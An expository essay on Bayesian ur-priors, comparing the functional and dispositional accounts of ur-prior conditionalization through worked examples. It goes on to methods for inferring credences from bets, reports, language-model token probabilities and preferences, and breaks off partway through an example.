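# Recovering an agent's prior beliefs from its behaviour

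## What an ur-prior is

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies degrees of belief and how they should change with evidence. Bayesians write a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An ur-prior, sometimes called a hypothetical prior, is a probability function that gives an agent's credences at a given time when combined with the evidence the agent has at that time. The ur-prior itself contains none of that evidence. It captures how the agent weighs evidence, so two people with the same ur-prior but different credences must have different evidence.

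Nobody can observe an ur-prior directly, so an observer has to infer it from what an agent says and does under different bodies of evidence. This inference requires the arithmetic that links a prior, a piece of evidence and a credence.

### Credences and evidence

Most Bayesians accept two norms. Probabilism is the requirement that credences obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. For credences that obey the axioms, the conditional probability of A given B is

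cr(A | B) = cr(A and B) / cr(B), provided cr(B) is above 0.

The proviso about obeying the axioms is needed because the ratio can otherwise exceed 1. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, the philosopher Christopher Meacham imagines someone with a credence of 0.6 in "A and E" but only 0.3 in E. The ratio would give her a credence of 2 in A, which is hard to interpret.

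The other norm is conditionalization. When an agent with credences cr learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any A should equal her old cr(A | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a mechanical procedure in which the agent sets her credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The ratios between the remaining credences stay the same.

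Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, has an example small enough to carry through in full. Someone (call her Ruth) has been indoors all day and has a credence of 0.5 that it is raining. She is about to look out of the window. Her eyes are good but not perfect: when it looks rainy it is raining nine times in ten, and when it looks dry it is dry nine times in ten. Her credences before and after a rainy-looking view are these:

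| Possibility | Before looking | After it looks rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and it looks rainy | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| No rain, but it looks rainy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rain, but it looks dry | 0.05 | 0 |
| No rain, and it looks dry | 0.45 | 0 |

The same update is shorter to calculate in odds. The likelihood of a piece of evidence on a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here a rainy look has likelihood 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is not, a ratio of 9. Ruth starts at odds of 1:1. Multiplying by 9 gives 9:1, which is again a credence of 0.9.

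Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio.

Ruth's log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.2, using natural logarithms. Had she started at a credence of 0.2, which is odds of 1:4, the same view would have raised her odds to 9:4, a credence of about 0.69. Her credence would have risen by 0.49 instead of 0.40, but her log-odds would still have risen by about 2.2. Log-odds are therefore convenient for separating an agent's starting credence from the effect of the evidence.

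### From conditionalization to ur-prior conditionalization

Ordinary conditionalization takes an agent from her earlier credences to her later ones. Ur-prior conditionalization bypasses the earlier credences:

cr(A) = up(A | E),

where up is the ur-prior and E is the evidence the agent holds now. For an agent who starts out with credences equal to her ur-prior, never slips and never forgets, the two rules agree. If she learns E1 and then E2, conditionalizing twice gives up(A | E1 and E2), and so does conditionalizing the ur-prior once on everything she knows. The rules come apart for agents who make mistakes or lose evidence, and that is every agent anyone is likely to study.

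Suppose Ruth looked out of the window yesterday and saw what looked like rain. She should have raised her credence that it was raining from 0.5 to 0.9, but she was distracted and raised it only to 0.6. Today she finds a wet umbrella in the hall, which she considers four times as likely if it rained yesterday as if it did not, regardless of how things looked from the window. What should her credence in yesterday's rain be now? Starting from 0.6, her odds go from 3:2 to 6:1, a credence of about 0.86. If she had updated properly yesterday, they would have gone from 9:1 to 36:1, a credence of about 0.97.

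The second answer, 0.97, seems right, since the first builds yesterday's error into today's belief. Meacham considers the possible readings of the ordinary rule and finds that none gives 0.97 without problems. If the rule is to update whatever credences she had just before the new evidence, she gets 0.86. If it applies to every stretch of time, it requires 0.97 measured from before she looked and 0.86 measured from last night, and she cannot have both. A third reading requires her either to update last night's credences or not to have had them. This avoids the contradiction, but she did have them, and the reading gives no guidance on how to correct the error.

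Ur-prior conditionalization does not use Ruth's credence of 0.6 from last night. It conditions her ur-prior on all her evidence, the view and the umbrella, which gives 0.97. This repair works only if the ur-prior is something about Ruth that persists through the slip, such as her standing dispositions. On the functional account, an ur-prior is any function that matches her credences at every time. On that account, Ruth no longer has one, because any function that matches her credences before she looked gives 0.9 afterwards, and she went to 0.6.

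Forgetting is a problem for ordinary conditionalization. Ruth knows that someone is about to toss a fair coin, and her credence in heads is 0.5. She sees it land heads, and her credence rises to 1. Later she remembers the toss but forgets how the coin landed. Surely her credence should return to about 0.5. Ordinary conditionalization forbids this, because if cr(heads) is 1, then cr(heads | E) is also 1 for any E she considers possible. In log-odds, certainty is infinite, so no finite shift can undo it. Ur-prior conditionalization allows the return to 0.5, because all she now knows about the toss is that the coin was fair, and her ur-prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 given that evidence.

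Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, defends the ordinary rule against such cases. He argues that it describes an ideal to aim at, as one might describe perfect tournament chess, an analogy he takes from David Christensen. An ideal agent might never make mistakes or forget. This is a reasonable defence of conditionalization as a norm, but it doesn't help much in describing an actual agent, whose present credences may depend heavily on old mistakes and on evidence it no longer has.

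### Why there is no early belief to look up

Some philosophers, including Beddor, use "ur-prior" to mean an agent's credences before she has any evidence about the world. On the wider usage, an ur-prior need not be a state the agent was ever in. Meacham mentions beings who have existed forever and so have no first credences. He also describes a robot whose makers switch it on with some proposition E already in its memory. The robot's first credences already reflect E, so they don't show how it would judge matters without E.

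A person's ur-prior may never have been their actual state of mind. Whether that is unusual or normal depends on what counts as evidence. David Lewis identified a person's evidence with the possibilities compatible with her present perceptual experience and memory. If he was right, people always have some evidence, so nobody's ur-prior has ever been their actual state of mind.

An observer has to infer an agent's ur-prior, and a single credence is a poor guide to it. Suppose an observer meets Ruth only after she has looked out of the window, and finds her at 9:1 for rain. She may have started at even odds and given the view a likelihood ratio of 9, started at 3:1 and given it a ratio of 3, or started at 9:1 and treated the view as irrelevant. To tell these histories apart, the observer needs Ruth's credence on some other body of evidence, for example before she looked or after she has forgotten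 the view.

Sometimes we can't work out an agent's ur-prior, however long we watch her. Meacham points out that if she is certain of E at every moment of her life, and some function fits all her credences, then other functions fit them too. There is one for every value of up(E) above 0 and up to 1. To choose between them, we would need facts about her dispositions, because her actual credences don't show what she would think without E.

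### Where the idea comes from

Meacham traces the rule to the 1950s and to Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* appeared in 1950. Carnap wanted to build a logic of induction on measures of how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* interprets a scientist's personal credences as the result of updating such a measure on all the relevant evidence available to her. In his late work, Carnap called the underlying function credibility and the resulting state credence. He treated an agent at the very beginning of her epistemic life as at most a teaching device.

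Isaac Levi's version, from 1980, is the confirmational commitment. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, defines it as a rule that assigns a state of credence to each state of full belief the agent might come to be in, including those she never reaches. If the rule respects conditional probability, the credences it assigns to the state of ignorance determine all the others. This is close to Carnap's view, but Levi thought Carnap was wrong to treat credibility functions as permanent, and held that an inquirer can revise her commitment for good reason. He also denied that the commitment is a disposition, since a person can have it and regularly fail to live up to it, as with a promise. He did not think it had to consist of a single probability function, because an agent may be undecided among several.

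An agent's commitment about how to weigh evidence can change over time. Her changes in credence follow from her earlier conditional probabilities only while that commitment stays the same. So if an observer sees her violate ordinary conditionalization between Monday and Friday, she may have made a mistake, or she may have changed her mind about how to weigh evidence.

Brian Skyrms in 1983, Meacham in 2008, Michael Titelbaum in 2013 and Brian Hedden in 2015 later used ur-priors to deal with another problem, lost evidence. Timothy Williamson starts from a probability measure of "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation", which describes the hypotheses more than anyone's psychology. Carnap in 1950, Williamson and Hedden also held that a given body of evidence permits only one rational state of belief. Recovering a particular agent's ur-prior does not depend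 on that view, because people may well differ in how they weigh evidence, whether or not they should.

### What an ur-prior is for

The obvious use of an ur-prior is prediction. Four ravens, each black or not, can form sixteen possible patterns. One agent spreads her credence evenly over the sixteen. Another gives a credence of 1/5 to each possible number of black ravens, from none to four, and divides it evenly among the patterns with that number. (Carnap proposed the second scheme in 1950, under the name c*.) Before any observation, both agents have credence 1/2 that a given raven is black. After they see two black ravens, four patterns remain. The first agent considers these equally likely, so her credence that the third raven is black is still 1/2. The second agent gives the pattern with four black ravens far more weight than the others, so his credence rises to 3/4.

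Both agents obey the axioms and conditionalize, and they gave identical answers about single ravens. They differ in what they count as evidence for what. Only the second agent treats black ravens as a guide to the colour of the next raven. Before either agent saw a bird, an observer who knew both ur-priors could have predicted that their beliefs would diverge.

An agent's present credences often don't show such relations of support. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, and he took this as strong support for the theory. But someone already certain of the drift has a credence of 1 in it, so conditionalizing on it changes none of her credences. If evidence supports a theory only when it raises her credence in that theory, the drift supports no theory. Meacham suggests using the ur-prior instead. Let B be the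 background information we take for granted. Then evidence E supports hypothesis H for this agent if up(H | B and E) is greater than up(H | B). This comparison makes sense even for the robot that had E in memory from its first moment.

It also helps to know whether two people disagree because they have different evidence or because they weigh the same evidence differently. If Ruth and her brother differ over the rain because only she has looked outside, she can settle the dispute by telling him what she saw, provided he believes her and they weigh evidence alike. The two raven-watchers have seen the same birds, so they have no evidence to share. Scientific disputes can be like this too. When two theories fit the data but one is simpler and the other more unified, reasonable people may differ over which virtue counts for more. Levi treats the two kinds of difference separately when he describes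 how such people might inquire together. They fall back on the full beliefs they share, and they adopt a weaker confirmational commitment that leaves open every probability function either of them would have allowed on those shared beliefs.

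## Choosing between the functional and the dispositional account

An observer has to choose between the two definitions of an ur-prior before looking for Ruth's, because they call for different observations. The choice also determines whether she still has one after her slip to 0.6. She does if it consists in her standing dispositions, but not if it has to fit her credences at every time.

### Six versions of the rule

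Meacham sorts existing proposals about what an ur-prior is into three kinds. On the first, it is the agent's initial credences. On the second, the functional account, it is any function that stands in the right relation to her credences and her evidence over time. On the third, it is what he calls her evidential standards, meaning some feature of her present state of mind that determines how she weighs evidence.

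"Evidential standards" is a label for a family of views. On the dispositional account, an agent's standards are her doxastic dispositions, meaning the credences she is now disposed to adopt on each possible body of evidence, whether or not she ever gets that evidence. Other views in the family use her normative beliefs (what she thinks she ought to believe on each body of evidence) or her doxastic intentions (what she means to believe). If she is unsure what she ought to believe, Meacham suggests averaging the credences she thinks might be right, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be right.

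What a person intends to believe can differ from what she is disposed to believe. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgement. Such a pilot might think she ought to suspend judgement about any sum she does at that altitude, and intend to do so, but still be disposed to trust her sums. An observer who works from behaviour will mostly see the disposition. There is also a more principled reason to prefer dispositions. As Meacham points out, one can plausibly hold that anything with beliefs has dispositions to form them, but it is much less plausible that anything with beliefs has intentions about what to believe.

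Each of the three proposals has a bare and a loaded version. The bare version places no rational constraints on the ur-prior beyond the basic rule, while the loaded version also requires it to satisfy whatever further norms of rationality one accepts. A standard example is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credence in an outcome to match what she takes its objective chance to be. Suppose a gambler is certain that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, yet has a credence of 0.25 in heads. His credences can still obey the axioms, and he can always conditionalize perfectly, so a bare account allows an ur-prior with this mismatch, but a loaded account that includes the Principal Principle rules it out.

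If the gambler's ur-prior is his initial credences or his evidential standards, the loaded rule directs him to the closest rational fit, which is the permitted function that differs least from the one he has. The loaded functional rule has no such step and instead requires a permitted function that fits his credences, but there isn't one.

Initial credences matter here only as a contrast. They don't help with beings who have always existed, or with a robot that starts with evidence in memory. The bare initial-credence rule also requires nothing of an agent whose first credences violated the probability axioms, because conditional probabilities are then undefined. Observers are also rarely present when an agent forms its first beliefs.

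### The two rules and the data they need

Write cr_t for the agent's credences at time t, and E_t for the evidence she has at t. Stripped of some of Meacham's logical notation, the bare functional rule is:

There ought to be a function up such that, at every time t, cr_t(A) = up(A | E_t) for every proposition A.

For the dispositional rule, let d_t be the function that encodes the agent's dispositions at t. The bare version is:

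At each time t, it ought to be that cr_t(A) = d_t(A | E_t) for every proposition A.

The loaded functional rule adds that up must be rationally permitted. The loaded dispositional rule replaces d_t with its closest rational fit. (When several functions fit equally well, the loaded rule is surprisingly hard to state, a difficulty that belongs with the question of how to find the closest fit.)

The important difference in the symbols is that only the dispositional ur-prior has a time subscript. It depends only on the agent's state of mind at that time, which may change, whereas a single functional ur-prior has to serve for her whole life.

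To apply the functional account, an observer needs a record of the agent's evidence and credences at each time. The record must be complete, or the observer must at least assume that the missing parts contain nothing unexpected. It must also follow the same agent throughout. It need not include what she would have thought in other circumstances.

The dispositional account requires a list of how the agent would respond to different bodies of evidence, most of which it will never encounter. Ten yes-or-no questions, each of which the agent might have answered yes, answered no, or left open, already allow 3^10, or 59,049, different bodies of evidence. In practice, an observer tests some of them and assumes that the agent would respond similarly to the rest. This is difficult with people. Once Ruth has looked out of the window and seen rain, the observer can't go back and show her a dry street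 instead, and by the time she has forgotten the view, her dispositions may have changed.

An observer could ask the agent "How likely is rain, supposing it looks dry outside?" and treat her answer as her response to a dry view. Her answer reports a conditional credence, which is evidence about her dispositions, and often good evidence, but the dispositional account is about what she would come to believe on learning the fact. The two can differ, as an example from Horowitz shows. Connie and Donnie both know that someone is choosing between a green lizard and a red salamander as a pet. Asked how likely the pet is to be green given that it is a lizard, both answer that it is practically guaranteed. On learning that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green, but Donnie becomes confident that it is blue. An observer who collected only their conditional credences would think them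 identical.

### One agent under both accounts

The two accounts can disagree about someone who has never made a mistake. Suppose that this time Ruth makes both updates correctly. Before she looks out of the window, she has a credence of 0.5 that it is raining and 0.5 that it will look rainy. It looks rainy, so she raises her credence in rain to 0.9, and when she finds the wet umbrella, she raises it to 0.97. But she is pessimistic about the weather, and if the street had looked dry, she would have lowered her credence in rain only to 0.4, when her earlier credences required 0.1.

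On the functional account, Ruth has many ur-priors. Suppose she has known throughout that it is November. As with any lifelong certainty, the functions that fit her credences can differ over how probable November was, and they can give rain in July any probability. But each must match her credences before she looked at the street, so each gives rain a probability of 0.1 given that it is November and the street looks dry. If Ruth had seen a dry street, her credence in rain would actually have been 0.4. The functions therefore fit everything she has believed but wrongly predict what she would have believed in that case, and nothing in her diary would reveal the error.

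On the dispositional account, the 0.4 counts. An agent who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes must have a present credence in rain that equals the average of the credences she would have after each possible view, weighted by how likely she thinks each view is. For Ruth the average is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65,

and her present credence is 0.5. No probability function matches all of these dispositions.

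This conclusion depends heavily on Ruth's credence that it will look rainy, which is easy to neglect. If the observer had never asked for it, the other three figures would have seemed consistent, because a probability function that gives a rainy view a probability of 0.2 fits them exactly (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). To detect an inconsistency like Ruth's, an observer has to know what the agent expected to see as well as how she would respond to it.

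On Meacham's formulation, the bare rule applies only where the agent's evidential standards form a probability function, so it requires nothing of Ruth. The loaded rule uses the closest rational fit to her standards, but more than one change would make her rational: she could respond to a dry view with a credence of 0.1 in rain, start with a credence of 0.65 in rain, or expect a rainy view with a credence of only 0.2. The first change leaves everything she has actually believed alone. Each of the others implies that one of her actual credences was wrong before she looked, because of a response she never had occasion to make.

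Someone who judges rationality by track record will say it is unfair to fault Ruth's actual beliefs for that reason, and will prefer the functional account. But her good record is partly luck, since on her own estimate she had an even chance of seeing a dry street and responding badly to it. If the aim is to find out how she weighs evidence, the response she would have made is as relevant as the one she did make.

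### Whether the dispositional rule is empty

The most serious objection to the bare dispositional rule is that it requires nothing of an agent. If an agent's ur-prior encodes what she is disposed to believe on each body of evidence, the rule amounts to "believe what you are disposed to believe", which Donnie, with his blue lizard, would satisfy. Meacham accepts that this makes the bare rule trivial.

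People can fail to act on their dispositions, as when a tired fluent speaker says "mouses". If Ruth's slip to 0.6 was a failure of this kind, it was an error even under the bare rule, because she was disposed to move to 0.9 and didn't. But if her dispositions include everything she would do in exactly those circumstances, including the distraction, then she was disposed to move to 0.6 and there was no error to correct. An observer has to choose between these readings anyway, because describing Ruth's dispositions requires deciding which of her responses express the way she weighs evidence and which are accidents.

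Meacham's answer is to adopt the loaded version. On that rule, agents should have the credences that follow from the closest rational fit to their dispositions, and many people don't. Ruth's response to a dry view would now count as a mistake under at least one repair, and so would the gambler's 0.25. This answer works, but it makes the rule depend on a list of rational norms and a way of measuring closeness, and people who disagree about either will find different ur-priors in the same agent.

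A neater solution would be to define the ur-prior by a single disposition, what the agent would believe if she had no evidence. Her credences in every other situation would then have to follow from it by conditionalization. This version is not trivial even when bare. If Ruth's starting credences were her credences on no evidence, conditionalization would require a credence of 0.1 after a dry view, and her 0.4 would violate it. The observer would also need only one entry from the catalogue of responses instead of tens of thousands.

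The one entry may not exist. If Lewis was right that people always have some evidence, then, as Meacham concludes, the no-evidence proposal makes no sense. Imagining the evidence away is also unreliable, because removing an agent's evidence can change how she weighs it. In an example Meacham borrows from Patrick Maher, an author knows that her work is popular and believes that its popularity is a sign of its importance, but she would not regard popularity as a sign of importance if she didn't know that her work was popular.

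If some background B stays fixed in every situation under study, as November did for Ruth, an observer can try to recover only up(A | B), without settling what underlies it. That is enough to predict the agent's beliefs wherever B holds.

### What each account can handle

The functional account does not face the triviality problem. Its difficulty is nearly the reverse, because after a single failure an agent can never satisfy the functional rule again. After Ruth's slip to 0.6, the rule gives her no guidance about what to believe next. An observer would find no ur-prior for an agent who made ten thousand flawless updates and one slip, just as for an agent who guessed all her life. Deleting the slip and fitting a function to the rest is sensible, but the functional account offers no way to tell which entry to delete. Perhaps 0.6 was right and the earlier 0.5 was careless.

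Meacham runs all the versions through a series of such problems, each of which someone has raised against ordinary conditionalization. His findings are these:

| Problem | Initial credences | Functional account | Evidential standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an updating error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correcting a breach of another norm, such as the Principal Principle | Loaded only | No | Loaded only |
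| Changing one's mind about what makes a theory good | No | No | Yes |
| Losing evidence | Unless she had it from the start | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping track of the time | No | Yes | Loaded only |
| Hearing of a new theory | With rare exceptions, no | No | Yes |
| Explaining how old evidence supports a theory | Unless she had it from the start | Unless she has it at all times | Yes |
| Avoiding the question of who counts as the same agent over time | No | No | Yes |

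Keeping track of the time is a problem because someone who watches an accurate clock is certain at nine that it is nine, and a minute later should be certain that it isn't. Under ordinary conditionalization, an agent who is certain of something stays certain of it. The functional account handles this case easily, since some function gives the right answer for each reading of the clock. An account based on evidential standards handles it only when loaded, because a sufficiently odd agent could have standards on which it is nine o'clock whatever the clock reads. A loaded account can rule out such standards.

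Cases in which an agent learns of a new theory favour the evidential-standards account. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.4 in theory T and 0.6 in theory U, and then hears of a rival theory, V, which explains the same phenomenon. She finds V attractive and gives it some credence, although she has no new evidence about the phenomenon itself. No single function can fit her credences both before and after, because she used to be certain that T or U was true. On the evidential-standards account, one can either treat her earlier neglect of V as an error she has now corrected or allow that her standards have changed. Only the second option lets her be blameless throughout, and it is unavailable to those who hold that each body of evidence permits exactly one rational state of belief.

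The last row concerns personal identity. Both the diary and the initial credences must belong to the same agent as the present credences, and Brian Hedden has argued that we should doubt whether there is a satisfactory account of what makes someone the same agent over time. The dispositional account doesn't need one, because it compares an agent's credences now with her dispositions now.

The dispositional rule allows an agent's standards to change but doesn't specify which changes are reasonable. Someone whose standards swung back and forth every morning could satisfy the rule on each day. Meacham thinks a defender can either deny that there are any norms for such changes or leave them for another theory to supply. The problem is more pressing for an observer, because any odd sequence of beliefs could result from one ur-prior and some mistakes, or from several ur-priors in succession. The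 observer can't tell which from the data without assuming some stability.

Meacham ends by recommending two of the six versions. The first is the bare functional account, combined with the view that agents who have just come into existence have no evidence. He argues that it is strictly better than ordinary conditionalization, because it requires no new psychological machinery and still deals with lost evidence, the time of day and old evidence. The second is the loaded evidential-standards account, which he considers the most promising overall because it can deal with every problem in the table. Its defenders, however, must explain what the standards are and which fit is closest. He recommends evidential standards in general, without singling out dispositions as the right way to understand them.

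### Actual, planned and dispositional updating

Later work on ordinary conditionalization bears on the choice, though it concerns how an agent moves from earlier credences to later ones, not ur-priors. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, separates three norms that often share a name. Actual Conditionalization governs how an agent actually changes her credences, Plan Conditionalization governs the updating plan she endorses, and Dispositional Conditionalization governs the plan she is disposed to follow. An agent can satisfy one and violate another, as does the Ruth who updated faultlessly, who satisfies the actual norm but violates the dispositional one.

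An argument from plans or dispositions to actual behaviour needs extra premises. The usual argument from plans assumes that the agent knows in advance which pieces of evidence she might receive, that she must plan a response to each, and that she must then carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these premises, and Pettigrew himself denies the last. The argument from dispositions is shorter. If agents have updating dispositions, then any actual update manifests one, so an update that breaks the rule reveals a disposition that breaks it. An observer who infers dispositions from behaviour reasons in much the same way.

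The dispositional account works smoothly only if the agent has exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew thinks it natural to allow for chancy dispositions, and gives the example of a meteorologist called Condi. A hurricane has reached one of four towns. Condi's credences are 0.60 for Panama City, 0.20 for Pensacola, 0.15 for Mobile and 0.05 for Biloxi. Only the first two are in Florida. If she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditionalization requires 0.75 for Panama City and 0.25 for Pensacola. Condi instead always moves to either 0.70 and 0.30 or 0.80 and 0.20.

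If Condi is equally likely to do either, her average response is 0.75 and 0.25. An observer who saw her respond once would conclude that she violates conditionalization, but one who could repeat the trial many times would find a probability function that matches her average response. The bare dispositional account, as Meacham formulates it, doesn't settle which observer has described her dispositions correctly. It assigns one credence to each proposition on each body of evidence, so it has to be extended to cover Condi.

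It is also unclear whether Condi is irrational at all. One traditional argument for conditionalization is that anyone who violates it will accept a pair of bets, one before the evidence arrives and one after, that leave her worse off whatever happens. Pettigrew proves that no such pair exists for Condi. Arguments from expected accuracy count against her if we score her rule in each situation by averaging over her possible responses, but not if we treat the response she ends up with as part of the situation. Pettigrew sees no good reason to forbid the second method, so it remains open whether a loaded account should count her variability as a fault.

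The same paper contains a warning for the functional account. Pettigrew shows that nearly any single actual update can be represented as conditionalizing, provided the agent becomes certain of what she learned. This is done by enlarging her prior to cover how she will react. Once "Condi hears Florida and goes to 0.70" has its own probability, conditionalizing on that longer proposition yields 0.70. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends an older result of this kind by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, and works out exactly when a shift from a prior to a set of later credences can be represented this way. So an observer who counts an agent's reaction as part of her evidence can find a prior for almost anyone. If Condi's evidence is only that the hurricane hit Florida, the enlarged function gives 0.75, as the original one did, which still doesn't match her 0.70. The functional account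 has content only if the observer fixes what the agent's evidence was before looking for a function that fits.

Horowitz argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition. We naturally judge a plan from the planner's point of view, by asking how things will go if she carries it out. Suppose a friend who likes you to be right is choosing a pet from a red salamander, a spotted salamander and a green lizard. She will buy the red one if you come to believe that the pet is red. If you learn that the pet is a salamander and conditionalize, your credence that it is red will be 0.5. A plan to become certain that it is red does better, because carrying it out makes the belief true. We more naturally judge a disposition from outside, and there it is reasonable to ask only that the agent's response to what she has learned cohere with her earlier credences.

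This counts against using intentions as the ur-prior. Someone who planned to be certain of a red salamander would be departing from her own conditional credences for a good reason, and an observer who inferred her prior beliefs from her plans would mistake what she foresees about a friend for an opinion about salamanders. But this doesn't prove that conditionalizing dispositions are rational. Horowitz only sketches an argument for that, and her argument is about conditionalizing on new evidence, so it supports a dispositional ur-prior only indirectly.

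### From a norm to a measurement

All of these rules are proposals about how a rational agent's credences ought to relate to her evidence. They were not proposed as ways to measure anyone's credences. To use them for measurement, one has to ask whether an agent's credences actually relate to her evidence in that way, which the rules do not guarantee.

Dropping the "ought" changes the force of the objections. The bare dispositional account was trivial as a rule because nobody could fail to follow it, but it isn't trivial as a description. No probability function matches all of Ruth's dispositions, and the same might well be true of everyone. The loaded account, which had seemed the better of the two, becomes riskier. Its closest rational fit for the gambler gives heads a probability of 0.5, which may be good advice but predicts his bets badly. If each body of evidence permits only one rational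 state of belief, the loaded account also returns the same function for every agent, so it reveals nothing about any particular one.

Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that ur-prior conditionalization is hard to justify by appeal to the goal of having accurate beliefs. Any such justification, he argues, has to assume that an agent can rationally be certain, before any experience, that her evidence will always be true and that she will always know what it is. That assumption conflicts with the view that evidence can include substantial facts about the external world. If he is right, the rule loses one kind of support as a norm, but a function could still describe an agent accurately even if no argument shows that she ought to conform to it.

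An observer still has to choose one description of Ruth's evidence and keep to it. When she looks out at real rain, the observer might record her evidence as "it looks rainy" or as "it is raining". Her credence of 0.9 in rain makes sense on the first description. On the second, every probability function requires a credence of 1, so Ruth appears to have made a mistake.

The bare accounts come first in recovering a prior, and the choice between them depends largely on what the observer can do. An observer who has only a record of what the agent believed can apply the functional account, but should not expect the result to hold for evidence the agent never had. If the observer can also present the agent with new evidence, they can test the dispositional account, which better predicts what the agent would believe next. Loaded constraints are useful afterwards for describing how far the agent's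 dispositions fall short of a standard the observer has stated openly.

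## Getting from behaviour to credences

Both accounts of the ur-prior start from an agent's credences, but an observer sees only behaviour, such as Ruth taking an umbrella, accepting a bet or saying "almost certainly". To infer a numerical credence from any of these, the observer has to assume something about how Ruth's credences lead to what she does, and any error in that assumption carries through to the inferred prior.

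### Bets, reports and next-word probabilities

One method is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it is raining, and Ruth would pay at most 90p for it. We would naturally conclude that her credence in rain is 0.9. This assumes that each penny is worth the same to her, that she neither enjoys nor dislikes gambling, and that the offer doesn't change her opinion. The offer might well change her opinion, because if a stranger is keen to sell her a cheap ticket on rain, she may suspect that he has seen the forecast.

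It is cheaper to ask Ruth for a number. She then has to know her own credence, use numbers as the observer does, and want to answer truthfully. Money can give her a reason to be truthful. Suppose she reports x as her credence in rain, and pays a fine of (1 − x)² pounds if it is raining and x² pounds if it isn't. (This is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy.) If her credence is c, the fine she expects is

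c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²,

which is smallest when x = c. With a credence of 0.9, she expects to lose 9p if she reports 0.9, and 10p if she reports either 0.8 or 1. The incentive to be exact is small, but it favours the true answer.

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that a credence is not a feeling of conviction. If it were, probabilism would require people to feel the greatest possible conviction about every logical truth, and it is hard to see why rationality should demand that. It is also unclear why such a feeling should respond to evidence or guide choices. If he is right, Ruth's answer does not simply report how strongly she feels convinced, and the observer has to interpret it like the rest of her behaviour.

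Language models provide a third kind of data. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An observer with access to these probabilities can enter the question "Is it raining?" and read off the probability of "yes", without any bets or fines. But this is the probability of a word, and to treat it as a credence, the observer has to assume that it reflects the model's confidence that it is raining.

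### Deriving credences from preferences

*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) divides the main approaches to measuring belief into epistemic and decision-theoretic ones. Decision-theoretic approaches start from preferences, but the price of Ruth's ticket depends both on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she values money. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to separate the two using only an agent's preferences between gambles.

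His method begins with a proposition to which Ruth gives a credence of 1/2 and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a concert ticket to a mug. The observer offers her a choice between "concert if heads, mug if tails" and "mug if heads, concert if tails". If she considered heads more likely, she would choose the first gamble. If she is indifferent, her credence in heads is 1/2.

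We can now use the coin to measure value. Let the concert be worth 100 and the mug 0. If Ruth is indifferent between a dinner for certain and a gamble on the coin between concert and mug, the dinner is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a coat for certain and a gamble between concert and dinner, the coat is worth 75. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and a different choice would leave the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged.

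Finally, the observer offers a gamble on rain. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between the coat for certain and "concert if it rains, mug if it stays dry". Then 75 = 100 × cr(rain), so her credence in rain is 0.75. In general,

cr(A) = (value of the sure prize − value of the prize if A is false) / (value of the prize if A is true − value of the prize if A is false).

This goes wrong if the concert is outdoors, because a wet concert is worth less to her than a dry one. Ramsey avoided the problem by treating the prizes as complete ways the world might go, so that a wet concert and a dry one are different prizes. This works in theory, but no experimenter can hand out such prizes.

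Leonard Savage's 1954 version works out credences before values. To learn which of two events Ruth considers more likely, the observer asks which one she would rather have a prize depend on, keeping the prize the same. To put numbers on her credence in rain, the observer can compare rain with four tosses of a fair coin, which have sixteen equally likely results. If she would rather have the concert depend on rain than on a set of eleven of these results, but would rather have it depend on a set of thirteen than on rain, her credence in rain lies between 11/16 and 13/16, and using more tosses narrows that range.

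Savage proved that this procedure gives a single answer if Ruth's preferences obey certain axioms. Her preferences must be transitive, for instance, and if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that result must not affect her choice between them. There is then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem.

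Decision theorists have used representation theorems both to measure credences and to argue that rational credences must obey the probability axioms. Richard Bradley complains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004) that they have rarely distinguished the two projects. The difference matters for recovering a prior because Savage's method assigns a probability function to everyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms, so the credences it yields on any one occasion always cohere. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, the theorem assigns her no credences. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, objects that standard theorems require agents to maximize expected utility, and looks for weaker assumptions for measuring the credences of partly irrational agents.

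### The same choices with different credences

Suppose Ruth is indifferent between receiving £1 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry. If a pound is worth the same to her in either case, her credence in rain is 1/2. But perhaps she needs a taxi when it rains, and a pound is then worth twice as much to her. Her indifference now means that

2 × cr(rain) = 1 × (1 − cr(rain)),

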